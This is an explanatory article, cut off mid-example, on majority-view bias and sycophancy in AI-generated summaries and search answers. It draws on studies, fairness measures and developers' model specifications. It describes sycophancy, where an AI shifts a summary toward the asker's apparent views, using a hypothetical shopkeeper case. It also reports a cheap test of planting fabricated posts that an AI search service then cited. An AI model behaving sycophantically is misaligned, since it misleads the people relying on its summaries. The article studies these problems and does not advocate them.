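# Majority-view bias and sycophancy in AI-written summaries and recommendations

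## How an AI system turns many sources into one answer

A synthesised answer is one text, ranking or recommendation that an AI system produces from many sources. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, generated text that appears above the search results and links to some of the pages it draws on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also produce synthesised answers when they search the web before replying, and Reddit Answers, a tool on the discussion site Reddit, builds replies from its members' past conversations. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 an AI Overview appeared on about 40% of Google searches in the United States. In November 2026, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reported that the chatbot's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's (cited in Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*).

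An answer drawn from many sources can go wrong in two ways that are easy to miss, because every sentence in it may be accurate. Majority-view bias means giving the most common view more of the answer than its fair share, though people can reasonably disagree about what share is fair. Sycophancy means shifting the answer towards what the person asking seems to believe, or towards flattering them, without evidence to justify it. The two can push the answer in opposite directions when the person asking holds a minority view.

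In a hypothetical case, a town council proposes closing a street to cars, and 100 residents comment. Sixty support the closure, 30 oppose it, and 10 say that it will delay ambulances. A council officer asks an AI system for a one-paragraph summary. The support and opposition are easy to report. The other 10 comments are harder because those residents have not said which side they are on, and whether their prediction is right does not depend on how many people made it.

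### The stages

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first fetch documents and then write an answer from them. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, writes the answer. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the system sends the question to a search engine, gets back a list of page titles, addresses and short extracts, and writes a summary that cites the results that look most relevant. More elaborate versions write several queries, read more of each page, and keep searching until they have an answer. The council officer could skip the search by pasting in all 100 comments, but with 10,000 comments the system might again have to select which ones to use.

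To find documents, an AI system often first rewrites the user's question as search queries, a step that *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) treats as a normal part of generative search. This step can favor a common view because more of the matching pages express it, and because the queries may include names and assumptions that the model learned in training. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) looked for the second effect by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shopping questions that named no brand and examining the first query it wrote, before it had received any web pages. In some contexts, that query already favored popular brands.

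Studies disagree on whether AI search favours well-known websites overall. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million search results and found that AI search linked more to the 1,000 busiest sites than traditional search did, and less to obscure ones. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that generative engines were significantly less likely to retrieve popular websites. Neither result shows whether AI search favours common views, because a popular website can carry an unpopular opinion.

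Next the system selects passages, and it may use only two remarks from a long discussion. Selection can favour a common view when the system picks whatever already has the most votes or the best position on the page. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each and compared the comments it used with those it left out. It strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use comments with formal, directive wording and less likely to use accounts of personal experience. Early votes attract later ones, so a comment may be at the top of a thread partly because it was posted first. If the council's web page had a "like" button, a cheerful comment from the first morning might collect 40 likes while a paramedic's comment from the last evening got none.

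The system then writes the answer, and limited space favors common views because a point that many sources share is the easiest to keep. Pew Research Center's July 2025 study, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that the median AI Overview was 67 words long. If the 10 residents got space in proportion to their number, they would have about seven of those words, just enough for "Some residents fear delays to emergency vehicles."

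The model may also change how certain the claims sound. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched the web first, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. The drop from 2.5% to 1.5% is the cleaner comparison, because Google's system uses a different model and gives terse answers anyway. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small, so newer or larger models may behave differently. Losing a tentative word can change a claim, for example by turning a warning that ambulances *might* be slower into a prediction that they will be.

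### What the writer brings with it

A language model brings habits to the task from its training, which happened months earlier and was unrelated to the task. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This training objective makes the model most readily predict what many people wrote many times.

Developers then adjust the model by preference training. They show human raters two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. They commonly use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. This rewards accurate and balanced answers when raters can recognise them, but few raters will read 100 comments to check a summary of them. Preference training can therefore favour a common view if raters prefer answers that sound familiar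 and settled, and sycophancy if they prefer answers that agree with the person asking, a tendency that researchers have measured.

A model that fetches documents still draws on what it learned in training. In the same audit of shopping questions, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three commercial systems, half of them with web search off. The systems cited brands in the top fifth for popularity 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the sample. This bias appeared with search off, so it came from the models' training, and it remained with search on.

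Popularity here means how often an item is chosen, mentioned, viewed or cited. Monaco and colleagues measured it by monthly Google searches for a brand's name in Italy. Quality is how well the item does what its user needs. The researchers acknowledge that popularity and quality often go together, since well-known brands may have earned their customers' trust. But search counts measure only popularity, and frequent mentions of a brand in the text a model processes are not a test of its product.

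### Five things called "the majority"

"Most people support the closure" looks like a simple statement. Once an AI system has produced it, "most" could refer to any of five groups. Suppose the council officer supplies the 100 comments, allows the system to search the web as well, and asks what should happen to the street. The groups might line up like this:

| Most of... | What one would count | Where they stand in the invented case |
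|---|---|---|
| the documents supplied | the residents' 100 comments | close the street |
| the pages retrieved | ten web pages that the search returned | keep it open; seven pages reprint one press release from shopkeepers |
| the training text | everything about such schemes in the text the model learned from | close shopping streets in big cities; small towns hardly come up |
| the experts | transport planners and ambulance managers | close it only if emergency vehicles can still get through |
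| the raters | people who compared answers during preference training | no view on this street, but a liking for answers that propose a compromise |

An answer such as "there is broad support for a trial closure" could draw on several of these at once, and the officer could not tell which.

Which majority *should* count depends on the question. If the council wants to know what residents think, their comments are the evidence and the planners' opinion is irrelevant. If it wants to know whether ambulances will be late, the views of the planners and ambulance managers should count for more than those of all 90 residents who never raised the matter.

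The majority view among retrieved pages is a particularly unreliable guide, because the pages retrieved can differ between systems and even between runs of the same system. When Goyal and colleagues repeated identical questions to Reddit Answers, most of the variation between runs came from what the system retrieved. Huang and colleagues found an overlap of only 24% between the 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most when searching and the 100 that Google's AI Overviews cited most. The majority is also cheap to manipulate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a single test purchase in which a vendor charged $14 to publish a fabricated research topic on five platforms. The posts were up within 28 minutes, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. One purchase can't show how often this works, but it does show that agreement among five pages may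 be weak evidence.

The view of the person asking is separate from all five. If the officer's request had come instead from someone who wrote, "I own the corner shop and this closure will ruin me. What did people say?", a summary that now opened with the 30 objections and put the 60 supporters in a subordinate clause would be sycophantic, because the comments would be the same as before. Telling the shopkeeper more about deliveries and parking would not be sycophantic, because that answers a need without changing how the summary presents the balance of opinion.

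### Why one answer matters more than a list of links

A list of ten links leaves readers to weigh the sources themselves. Even readers who open none of them see ten titles from several publishers, and if the publishers disagree, that may well be visible. Aral and colleagues describe the change from links to AI answers as a move from navigation to synthesis, where readers get one answer in one voice instead of choosing among sources. Readers who suspect that the answer weighs the sources wrongly can open them and check, but few do.

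Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 distinct Google searches in March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study does have two weaknesses. The researchers re-ran the searches in April, so some participants may have seen a different page from the one recorded. Google also shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less on results for those searches anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second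 weakness by adjusting for the form of the query and each person's habits. The gap remained, though this kind of adjustment cannot establish that the summaries caused it.

In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 desktop users in the United States to install a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and closed the gap on the page. Over 95% of the participants noticed no change or were unsure. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without. The groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the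 difference. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and report that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

Stephanie Wang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in an experiment with 1,100 people (summarised in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research*). Removing Google's AI features raised the rate of clicks to outside sites by 8.8 percentage points, while restricting people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, lowered it by 18.8 points.

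Many people already left Google without clicking through to a website, and for them AI overviews have changed what they see before they leave. The 54% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment didn't click even though they saw no overview. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026, with or without an overview, ended without a click to a website.

Chatbots send people to outside sites even less often. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries included a visit to an outside site, in US desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates Google's advantage, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that involve no web search. Press Gazette reports that in a survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, by contrast, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always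 or often click through to the original sources. Across all respondents, the figure was 4%, which the Reuters Institute (2026), in *Our podcast*, attributes largely to how few people use chatbots for news. The 42% figure is the relevant one here, but browsing records are a better guide because people may misremember or overstate how often they click through.

One large experiment, however, suggests that a synthesised answer need not narrow what people read, at least inside one newspaper's archive, where the same editors have handled every source. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the website of *The Washington Post* in late 2024, some of whom saw an AI answer above the usual results. The share of searches that led to a click on an article cited in the answer was 14 percentage points higher than in the comparison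 group, far above anything on Google. Reading was also less concentrated among readers with AI answers, with the ten most popular topics making up 36.7% of the total, compared with 41.1% among the rest. But Lee and colleagues inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, and they did not examine which side of a dispute the answers kept.

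## What it means to over-represent the majority

Whether a summary over-represents the majority depends on how much space the majority should get. Suppose an AI system turns the 100 comments on the street closure into five bullet points, four in favour and one against. A supporter could defend the summary by saying that most residents want the closure. An opponent could reply that each side of a dispute deserves equal space, and a paramedic could complain that the summary leaves out the one problem that could lead to a death. All three agree about what the summary contains but apply different standards, so "biased towards the majority" has no definite meaning until someone names a standard.

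Four standards cover most of what people have in mind:

1. Shares proportional to the sources: a view that makes up 30% of the comments gets 30% of the summary.
2. Equal space: each view gets the same room, however many people hold it.
3. Weight by evidence: a claim gets room according to how well the facts support it.
4. Weight by what is at stake: a claim gets room according to how much harm or benefit would follow if it were true.

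### The street in five points

Under the proportional standard, the 60 supporters should get 3 of the five bullet points, the 30 opponents 1.5, and the 10 residents worried about ambulances 0.5. Bullet points can't be split, so the writer must either drop the ambulance concern or give it a whole point, which doubles its share. Ten bullet points could be divided exactly (six, three and one), but a view held by only five residents would again be due half a point.

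Software that follows the proportional standard has to round as well. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) describes a method for picking a small sample of opinions for a language model to summarise. It sorts the opinions into classes, such as positive and negative, multiplies each class's share by the sample size, and rounds the result to get a target. It then goes through the opinions from most to least relevant, skipping any that would push a class over its target. With a sample of five, the target for the ambulance comments would be 0.5 before rounding, which the programming language Python rounds to 0. A sample of 50 would have room for five of them.

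The amplification ratio shows how far a summary departs from proportional shares. It is a view's share of the summary divided by its share of the sources, so a ratio above 1 means that the view got more than its proportional share. If four of the five points go to supporters, their ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. The opponents' ratio is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, and that of the ambulance comments is 0. Other ways of dividing the five points give different ratios:

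| Points for supporters, opponents, ambulances | Supporters' ratio | Opponents' ratio | Ambulance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

A 3, 2, 0 split gives the majority exactly its share but leaves out the ambulance comment, because the spare half point goes to the opponents. Anyone who checked only the majority's ratio would miss the omission.

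A ratio of 1 is fair only if proportional shares are fair. Under equal space, each of the three views would get a third of the summary, so a ratio of 3.33 for the ambulance comments would be fair. But the result would then depend largely on what the writer counts as one view. Supporters might want the closure for road safety, cleaner air or café tables. If the writer lists those as three separate views, supporters get three-fifths of the summary, compared with a third if they are listed as one.

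When the question is what residents want, giving each point space according to the evidence for it comes close to matching its share of the comments, because the comments are the evidence. On ambulance times, a test drive or the ambulance service's records would be better evidence than any comment. Either could reduce the space the ambulance point deserves, for example by showing that crews already avoid the street.

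The argument for giving the ambulance comment space anyway is that the danger is serious and the council could act on it. Once the council knows that most residents want the closure, another supportive comment is unlikely to change its plans. The ambulance comment might, because the council could fit a gate that crews can unlock, or choose a different street. Only 10 people raised the problem, but few residents have experience driving an ambulance, and even a serious danger can go unmentioned by most people if they haven't noticed it. However, under this standard anyone can claim a place in the summary by predicting a disaster, so there also needs to be some check on whether the evidence makes the prediction plausible.

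### Measures that researchers use

To test thousands of summaries, researchers need a standard that a computer can apply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, reject proportional shares as that standard because sources repeat themselves. In their example, 67% of a set of reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and cover four. A proportional summary would have to repeat a compliment to reach the positive share. They also point out that a summary can use words such as "most" and "a few" to show how common a view is without giving it more space.

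Their alternative, equal coverage, treats a summary as fair if a document has the same chance of being covered whichever group it belongs to. A language model first splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact. For every document and every sentence, another model then estimates the probability that the document entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is. The average of these probabilities over all documents is *p*, and the average within group *k* is *p(k)*. With *K* groups, the score is

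EC = (1/*K*) × the sum over all groups of |*p* − *p(k)*|

and a score of 0 is perfect.

In the street example, the split of bullets that this measure scores best depends on how much the residents repeat each other. If everyone within a group makes the same points, each comment supports every bullet its group receives. A 4, 1, 0 split then gives coverage of 0.8 for supporters, 0.2 for opponents and 0 for the ambulance comments, with an average of 0.54 over all 100 comments and a score of 0.38. A 2, 2, 1 split scores 0.07, and one bullet per group scores a perfect 0, because equal coverage in this case means equal space for each group. If all 100 residents instead make different points, each bullet covers one comment, and a perfect score requires bullets in proportion to the size of each group, such as six, three and one. Most real consultations would fall between these two cases.

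To see whether people share this idea of fairness, Li and colleagues had three people judge each of 25 product-review summaries for which equal coverage and proportional shares gave different results. The judgements were closer to equal coverage for 17 summaries and to proportional shares for eight. Each summary was based on only eight short reviews, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately, so the study offers limited support for using the measure on a long public consultation.

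Coverage parity, which they also propose, measures bias across many summaries. It takes each document's coverage, subtracts the average for its set, and averages the differences for each group over the whole collection. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a system that favours negative reviews in some summaries and positive ones in others can pass, while one that consistently favours negative reviews fails. The council could not use this measure to judge a single summary, but could use it to check whether opponents of road schemes are under-represented across many consultations.

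Coverage parity can miss majority-view bias completely. A system that always favours the larger side would get a perfect score if supporters outnumbered opponents in half of the consultations and opponents outnumbered supporters by the same margin in the other half, because the errors would cancel. Li and colleagues balanced their test sets so that each label was dominant equally often, and they had to examine the sets separately by dominant label to see the effect of being in the majority. Three members of the team used both measures again in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) to evaluate attempts to make summaries fairer. Huang and colleagues adapted the measures to AI search, where the groups were kinds of source instead of kinds of opinion.

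*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a response Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to the question, whether or not the answer appears in the source documents. The term refers to the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. By this definition, the 4, 1, 0 summary is at fault for leaving out one view entirely, not for giving supporters four points. A summary that spent 60 words on supporters and six on ambulances would pass on that count, but it could still fail for leaving out a reasonable option that no resident had mentioned, such as closing the street only during school hours.

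The ambulance worry less clearly counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could poll people and set a minimum level of support, and a minimum of 15% would exclude it. It could still qualify if someone looked for evidence and found it.

Distributional pluralism, another of their definitions, requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If the officer asked 100 times whether to close the street, about 60 answers should favour closure, 30 should oppose it and 10 should raise the issue of ambulances. A model that favoured closure 90 times would over-represent the majority. This is a sensible test for a model that simulates opinion surveys, but a poor one for a summary that the officer will read once, because any single answer could be completely one-sided. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the most frequent opinion may be harmful,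 and that someone has to decide whose opinions to match.

Only some of the town's residents wrote in, and a shopkeepers' association has more time to write than a nurse on night shifts. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) similarly criticises existing definitions of pluralism for including too little about how power, position and institutions shape the views people express. It also argues that some expressed preferences should get no weight at all. That seems right for threats and abuse, but it gives whoever decides which preferences to exclude a great deal of discretion.

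### Three hard cases

The first case is a settled scientific question, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Equal space works badly here because it creates what critics of journalism call false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism could do this if developers define "reasonable" badly. They cite Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 study of global warming coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it, though scientists were nowhere near evenly split. The reporters were following a professional norm of hearing both sides, which works better for disputes about taxes than for disputes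 about measurements. Sorensen and colleagues also cite Imundo and Rapp, who found in experiments published in 2021 that false balance can lower readers' estimates of how far scientists agree.

Proportional shares can fail on the same question if seven of the ten pages the system retrieves come from a few prolific doubters. Wikipedia's editors deal with this through a "due weight" rule. Articles should represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of their popularity with the public or editors. One of the policy's examples is the article on the Earth, which does not mention modern belief in a flat Earth. This is still a proportional standard, but editors apply it after removing unreliable sources, which provides most of the protection. The rule also depends on reliable sources being right more often than not.

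Due weight would be a bad rule for the council. Hardly any reliable publication will have covered one street in one town, so the residents' comments would count for almost nothing. The policy also keeps out the views of tiny minorities, even when those views are true. An encyclopedia can wait until better sources support such a view, but the council has to decide before any ambulance has been delayed.

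Evidence settles less on a divided moral question, such as whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients to die. Research can show how safeguards have worked in places that allow it, but not how to weigh a patient's freedom to choose against the risk of pressure on vulnerable people. If 65% of the public were in favour, a proportional answer would spend about two-thirds of its length on their arguments, even though an argument doesn't take longer to explain when more people believe it.

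Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for such questions called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. An answer that 80% of both sides call fair meets the second condition, but one that 95% of one side and 60% of the other call fair does not. This standard avoids counting words, and it can catch an answer that misleads with true statements, which an accuracy check would miss. However, someone has to define the sides. The 10 residents worried about ambulances have not taken a side, so an answer could win equal approval from supporters and opponents while leaving them out. On the climate question, an answer that understates the science could win more approval from people who reject it,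 which is a reason to use this standard only for disputes about values.

Many disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. A critic quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the rules that OpenAI published for its models in 2024, objects to vague even-handedness and wants models to separate factual claims from value judgements. On assisted dying, a model would state plainly what is known about the safeguards and then present the question of values as disputed.

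Counting goes most obviously wrong when a side effect is rare but grave. Suppose that 1,000 patients review a drug and two report liver failure. In a ten-point summary, their proportional share is 0.02 of a point. If the writer gives liver failure one point, its amplification ratio is 50, yet most patients would want to read it. Equal coverage might not help either. If the researchers label the reviews only as positive or negative, the two reports are grouped with complaints about the taste, and a summary could get a perfect score without mentioning them. Weighing by stakes puts liver failure in the summary, but the summary should also make clear that two reports among 1,000 reviews don't show that the drug caused it.

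Much of the conflict between these standards arises because summaries use space both to tell readers that a point exists and to show how many people made it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so. The council's summary might read, "Sixty residents support the closure and 30 oppose it. Ten others warn that it will delay ambulances, which the ambulance service could check." This shows the balance of opinion and still includes the ambulance warning. With 10,000 comments and dozens of views, the writer would still have to leave out some views and would need a standard for choosing which.

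### What developers tell their models

Developers have written rules on balance, but these leave much of the choice between standards open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists two user-level rules on perspectives, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum." Under the 2025 ranking, a user or developer can override a user-level rule only by explicit request, whereas hints in the conversation or the user's history are enough to override a "guideline." So a shopkeeper who mentions owning a shop should get the same balance as anyone else, but can still get a leaflet against the closure by asking for one.

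OpenAI has described the aim as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". In the 2025 version, its objectivity rule required models to divide their attention among views according to both how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them. That combines two of the four standards, and the two can conflict. Few residents share the worry about ambulances, so it would get little attention based on acceptance, but it could deserve more if the evidence for it turned out to be good.

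OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, introduced a document organised around five values, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Balance is not one of the five, though honesty and human agency are both relevant to it. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

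Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the equivalent document for Claude models, relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand most situations so thoroughly that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information in neutral wording on contested political and moral questions, but avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. An afternoon spent timing the drive could change whether the claim about slower ambulances counts as contested or clear.

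## Do summaries of opinions lose minority views?

AI-written summaries tend to cover unusual opinions less fully than common ones. In a large test, the gap was modest, and some of it would appear even in a summary that gave each view space in proportion to the number of people who held it. Summaries also leave people out for reasons that have little to do with how common their views are, such as speaking in the middle of a debate.

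### Unusual opinions in public consultations

The large test is DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees and how people would change the tipping system, 300 people in the United States answered in their own words, giving 3,000 opinions. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote down their own opinion and then rated a summary. They rated, from 1 to 5, how well it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

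Six ratings per summary are too few to show how well it represents each of several hundred comments. The researchers therefore used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts the score that a person with a given opinion would give a summary. They had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion it summarised. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Alibaba's tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then stopped improving.

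To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the respondent's life. They also asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. With every model, those who said yes got lower representativeness scores than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

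People can be wrong about how many others agree with them, so the researchers also used software to find unusual comments. The software turned each comment into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for comments with similar meanings. It grouped the tariff comments by whether they were positive, negative or neutral, and the AI comments by topic. Within each group, it compared every comment with its 20 nearest neighbours and flagged the most isolated 10%. Flagged comments scored about 0.03 lower than the others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked comments at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap for flagged comments did not come from comparing a small group with a large one. Across all ten original questions, the same test found an average gap of 0.036, with every model between 0.031 and 0.040.

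The people who said they held a minority opinion were mostly different from the people the software flagged. On each question, fewer than 10% of the comments picked out by either method were picked out by both. If each method had picked a tenth of the comments at random, that figure would be about 5%. One person who reported a minority opinion had written only that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do, a view many others shared. The software flagged someone who used AI to help brew kombucha, but that person did not report having a minority opinion.

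The software looked for unusual comments within each side, so neither set is the smaller side of an argument. In the street consultation, it might flag a supporter with an odd reason for the closure and none of the 30 opponents. The results therefore concern rare reasons and experiences, and don't show whether a summary underrepresents the side with fewer people.

One point on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the average gap for flagged comments is about 0.3 of a point on the raters' scale, and the largest gap on tariffs is about two-thirds of a point. The average gap can also be small even if the summary left out a few comments entirely.

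The judge is only a rough substitute for people. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. On two topics that were new to it, its correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20, although the tariff and AI questions were among those it had trained on. Using 1,000 comments would tend to cancel out random errors but not a consistent one. The judge's training data contained few unusual opinions, almost by definition, so it may underestimate how well a summary represents the people who hold them. Comparisons with the random groups can't rule this out, because those groups consist mostly of ordinary comments. A better check would be to ask people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

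Even a perfect judge would find a gap between groups in a strictly proportional summary. If the council's summary had ten points divided in exact proportion, every group's amplification ratio would be 1, but a typical supporter would probably still find more of their own views in it than the paramedic would. The researchers would have had to measure that ratio to show that models amplify the majority view among the comments. They measured something closer to Li and colleagues' equal coverage, under which any gap between groups is a fault.

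### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate

A summary of a debate should also make clear who said what. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether AI summaries do this, using 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Five models summarised each debate. Another model then used only the summary to reconstruct each speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and the researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech. A speaker would score badly if the summary attributed their argument to someone else. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found them accurate 96% of the time.

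Speaking order affected coverage more than the speaker's language did. Anthropic's two Claude models covered early speakers best. Two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. On a scale from 0 (nothing recovered) to 1 (a perfect match), the published regression implies that Claude Sonnet 4 typically scores about 0.46 for the first speaker but 0.17 for someone halfway through, while GPT-5 drops only from 0.50 to 0.42.

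The obvious remedy is to tell the model to give all speakers equal attention. Cunningham and colleagues tried that, and it did not reduce the bias. Dividing the work into stages did:

1. The model summarises each speech separately, noting the issue, position, argument and proposal.
2. It writes one summary of all the issues, another of all the positions, and so on.
3. It combines those summaries into one account of the debate.

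With Claude Sonnet 4, this raises the score for a speaker halfway through to about 0.26 and lowers the first speaker's to 0.38. When the researchers left out the second stage, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 improved mainly in their coverage of the last speakers.

DeliberationBank's researchers also looked for an order effect in two models' summaries of up to 1,000 comments and found none. This may be because short comments repeat one another. If the 500th comment makes the same point as the third, a summary that uses the third covers both. Such repetition doesn't help a member of the European Parliament in Cunningham and colleagues' test, because the summary has to connect the point with the right name.

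Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of that difference may arise because the automatic comparison with the original speeches is less reliable in those languages.

Coverage also differed by party. After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models covered left-of-centre speakers more fully than others, mostly by including more of what they said. Phi-4 showed a similar lean once the staged method made it leave out fewer speakers. The largest group in the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party, so this lean was not simply a bias towards the largest group, and a test only for majority-view bias would miss it.

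### Counting opinions before writing

A more specific instruction may work better than a general request for fairness. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, asked models to count opinions before summarising them. They took the idea from research in psychology, which found that people reason more accurately about "six out of eight" than about abstract probabilities. The method has three steps:

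1. The user names the groups to count, such as positive and negative reviews.
2. The model works out how many of the reviews belong to each group.
3. It writes a balanced summary that reflects those numbers.

The researchers tested it on 900 sets of eight Amazon product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. Opinions were evenly split in a third of the sets and divided 75% to 25% in one direction or the other in the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Meta, all now well behind the best models, wrote the summaries. The researchers judged them by the proportional standard.

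With a plain request, between 55% and 58% of the product-review summaries failed one of the fairness tests. Adding only the counting step raised the failure rate slightly for four of the five models. Counting helped more when the models were also told to think step by step. Compared with step-by-step thinking alone, the combination lowered the failure rate from 55.2% to 51.4% for GPT-4o-mini, from 54.9% to 52.7% for GPT-4o, and from 58.2% to 55.6% for the larger Llama model. Roughly two-thirds of the political-tweet summaries failed whichever instructions the models received.

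Huang, Fayek and Zhang also gave the models the correct numbers. This produced the fairest summaries on the two measures they used for the comparison, which suggests that poor counting is part of the problem. In one example they describe, the smaller Llama model gave its assessment without counting first. A council officer who already knows that the split is 60 to 30 may therefore get a fairer summary by including those numbers in the request.

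Counting keeps a view in the summary only if someone thought to count that view. If the officer asks how many residents support the closure and how many oppose it, the model could report both numbers correctly without mentioning ambulances.

### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, go further and take the balancing of opinions away from the model that writes the summary. They tested their system, AccSynth, on critics' reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film. In the wider collection that these came from, critics gave directly opposed verdicts on at least one aspect of about 40% of films. AccSynth works like this:

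1. A language model records whether each review is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
2. A formula combines these verdicts into one set, a step known as belief merging.
3. A language model turns each merged verdict into a sentence, such as "The pacing feels uneven."
4. It rewrites the sentences as a paragraph.

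The formula considers every possible set of verdicts, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Call one such set *w* and one critic's verdicts *c*. The distance between them is

d(*w*, *c*) = the sum over all aspects *j* of |*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

If every verdict is 0 or 1, this is the number of aspects on which the two disagree, known as the Hamming distance. The formula adds up the distances to all the critics,

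D(*w*) = the sum over all critics *c* of d(*w*, *c*)

and picks the set with the smallest total. If several sets tie, it averages them.

Suppose that three critics judge three aspects of a film:

| | Plot | Performances | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

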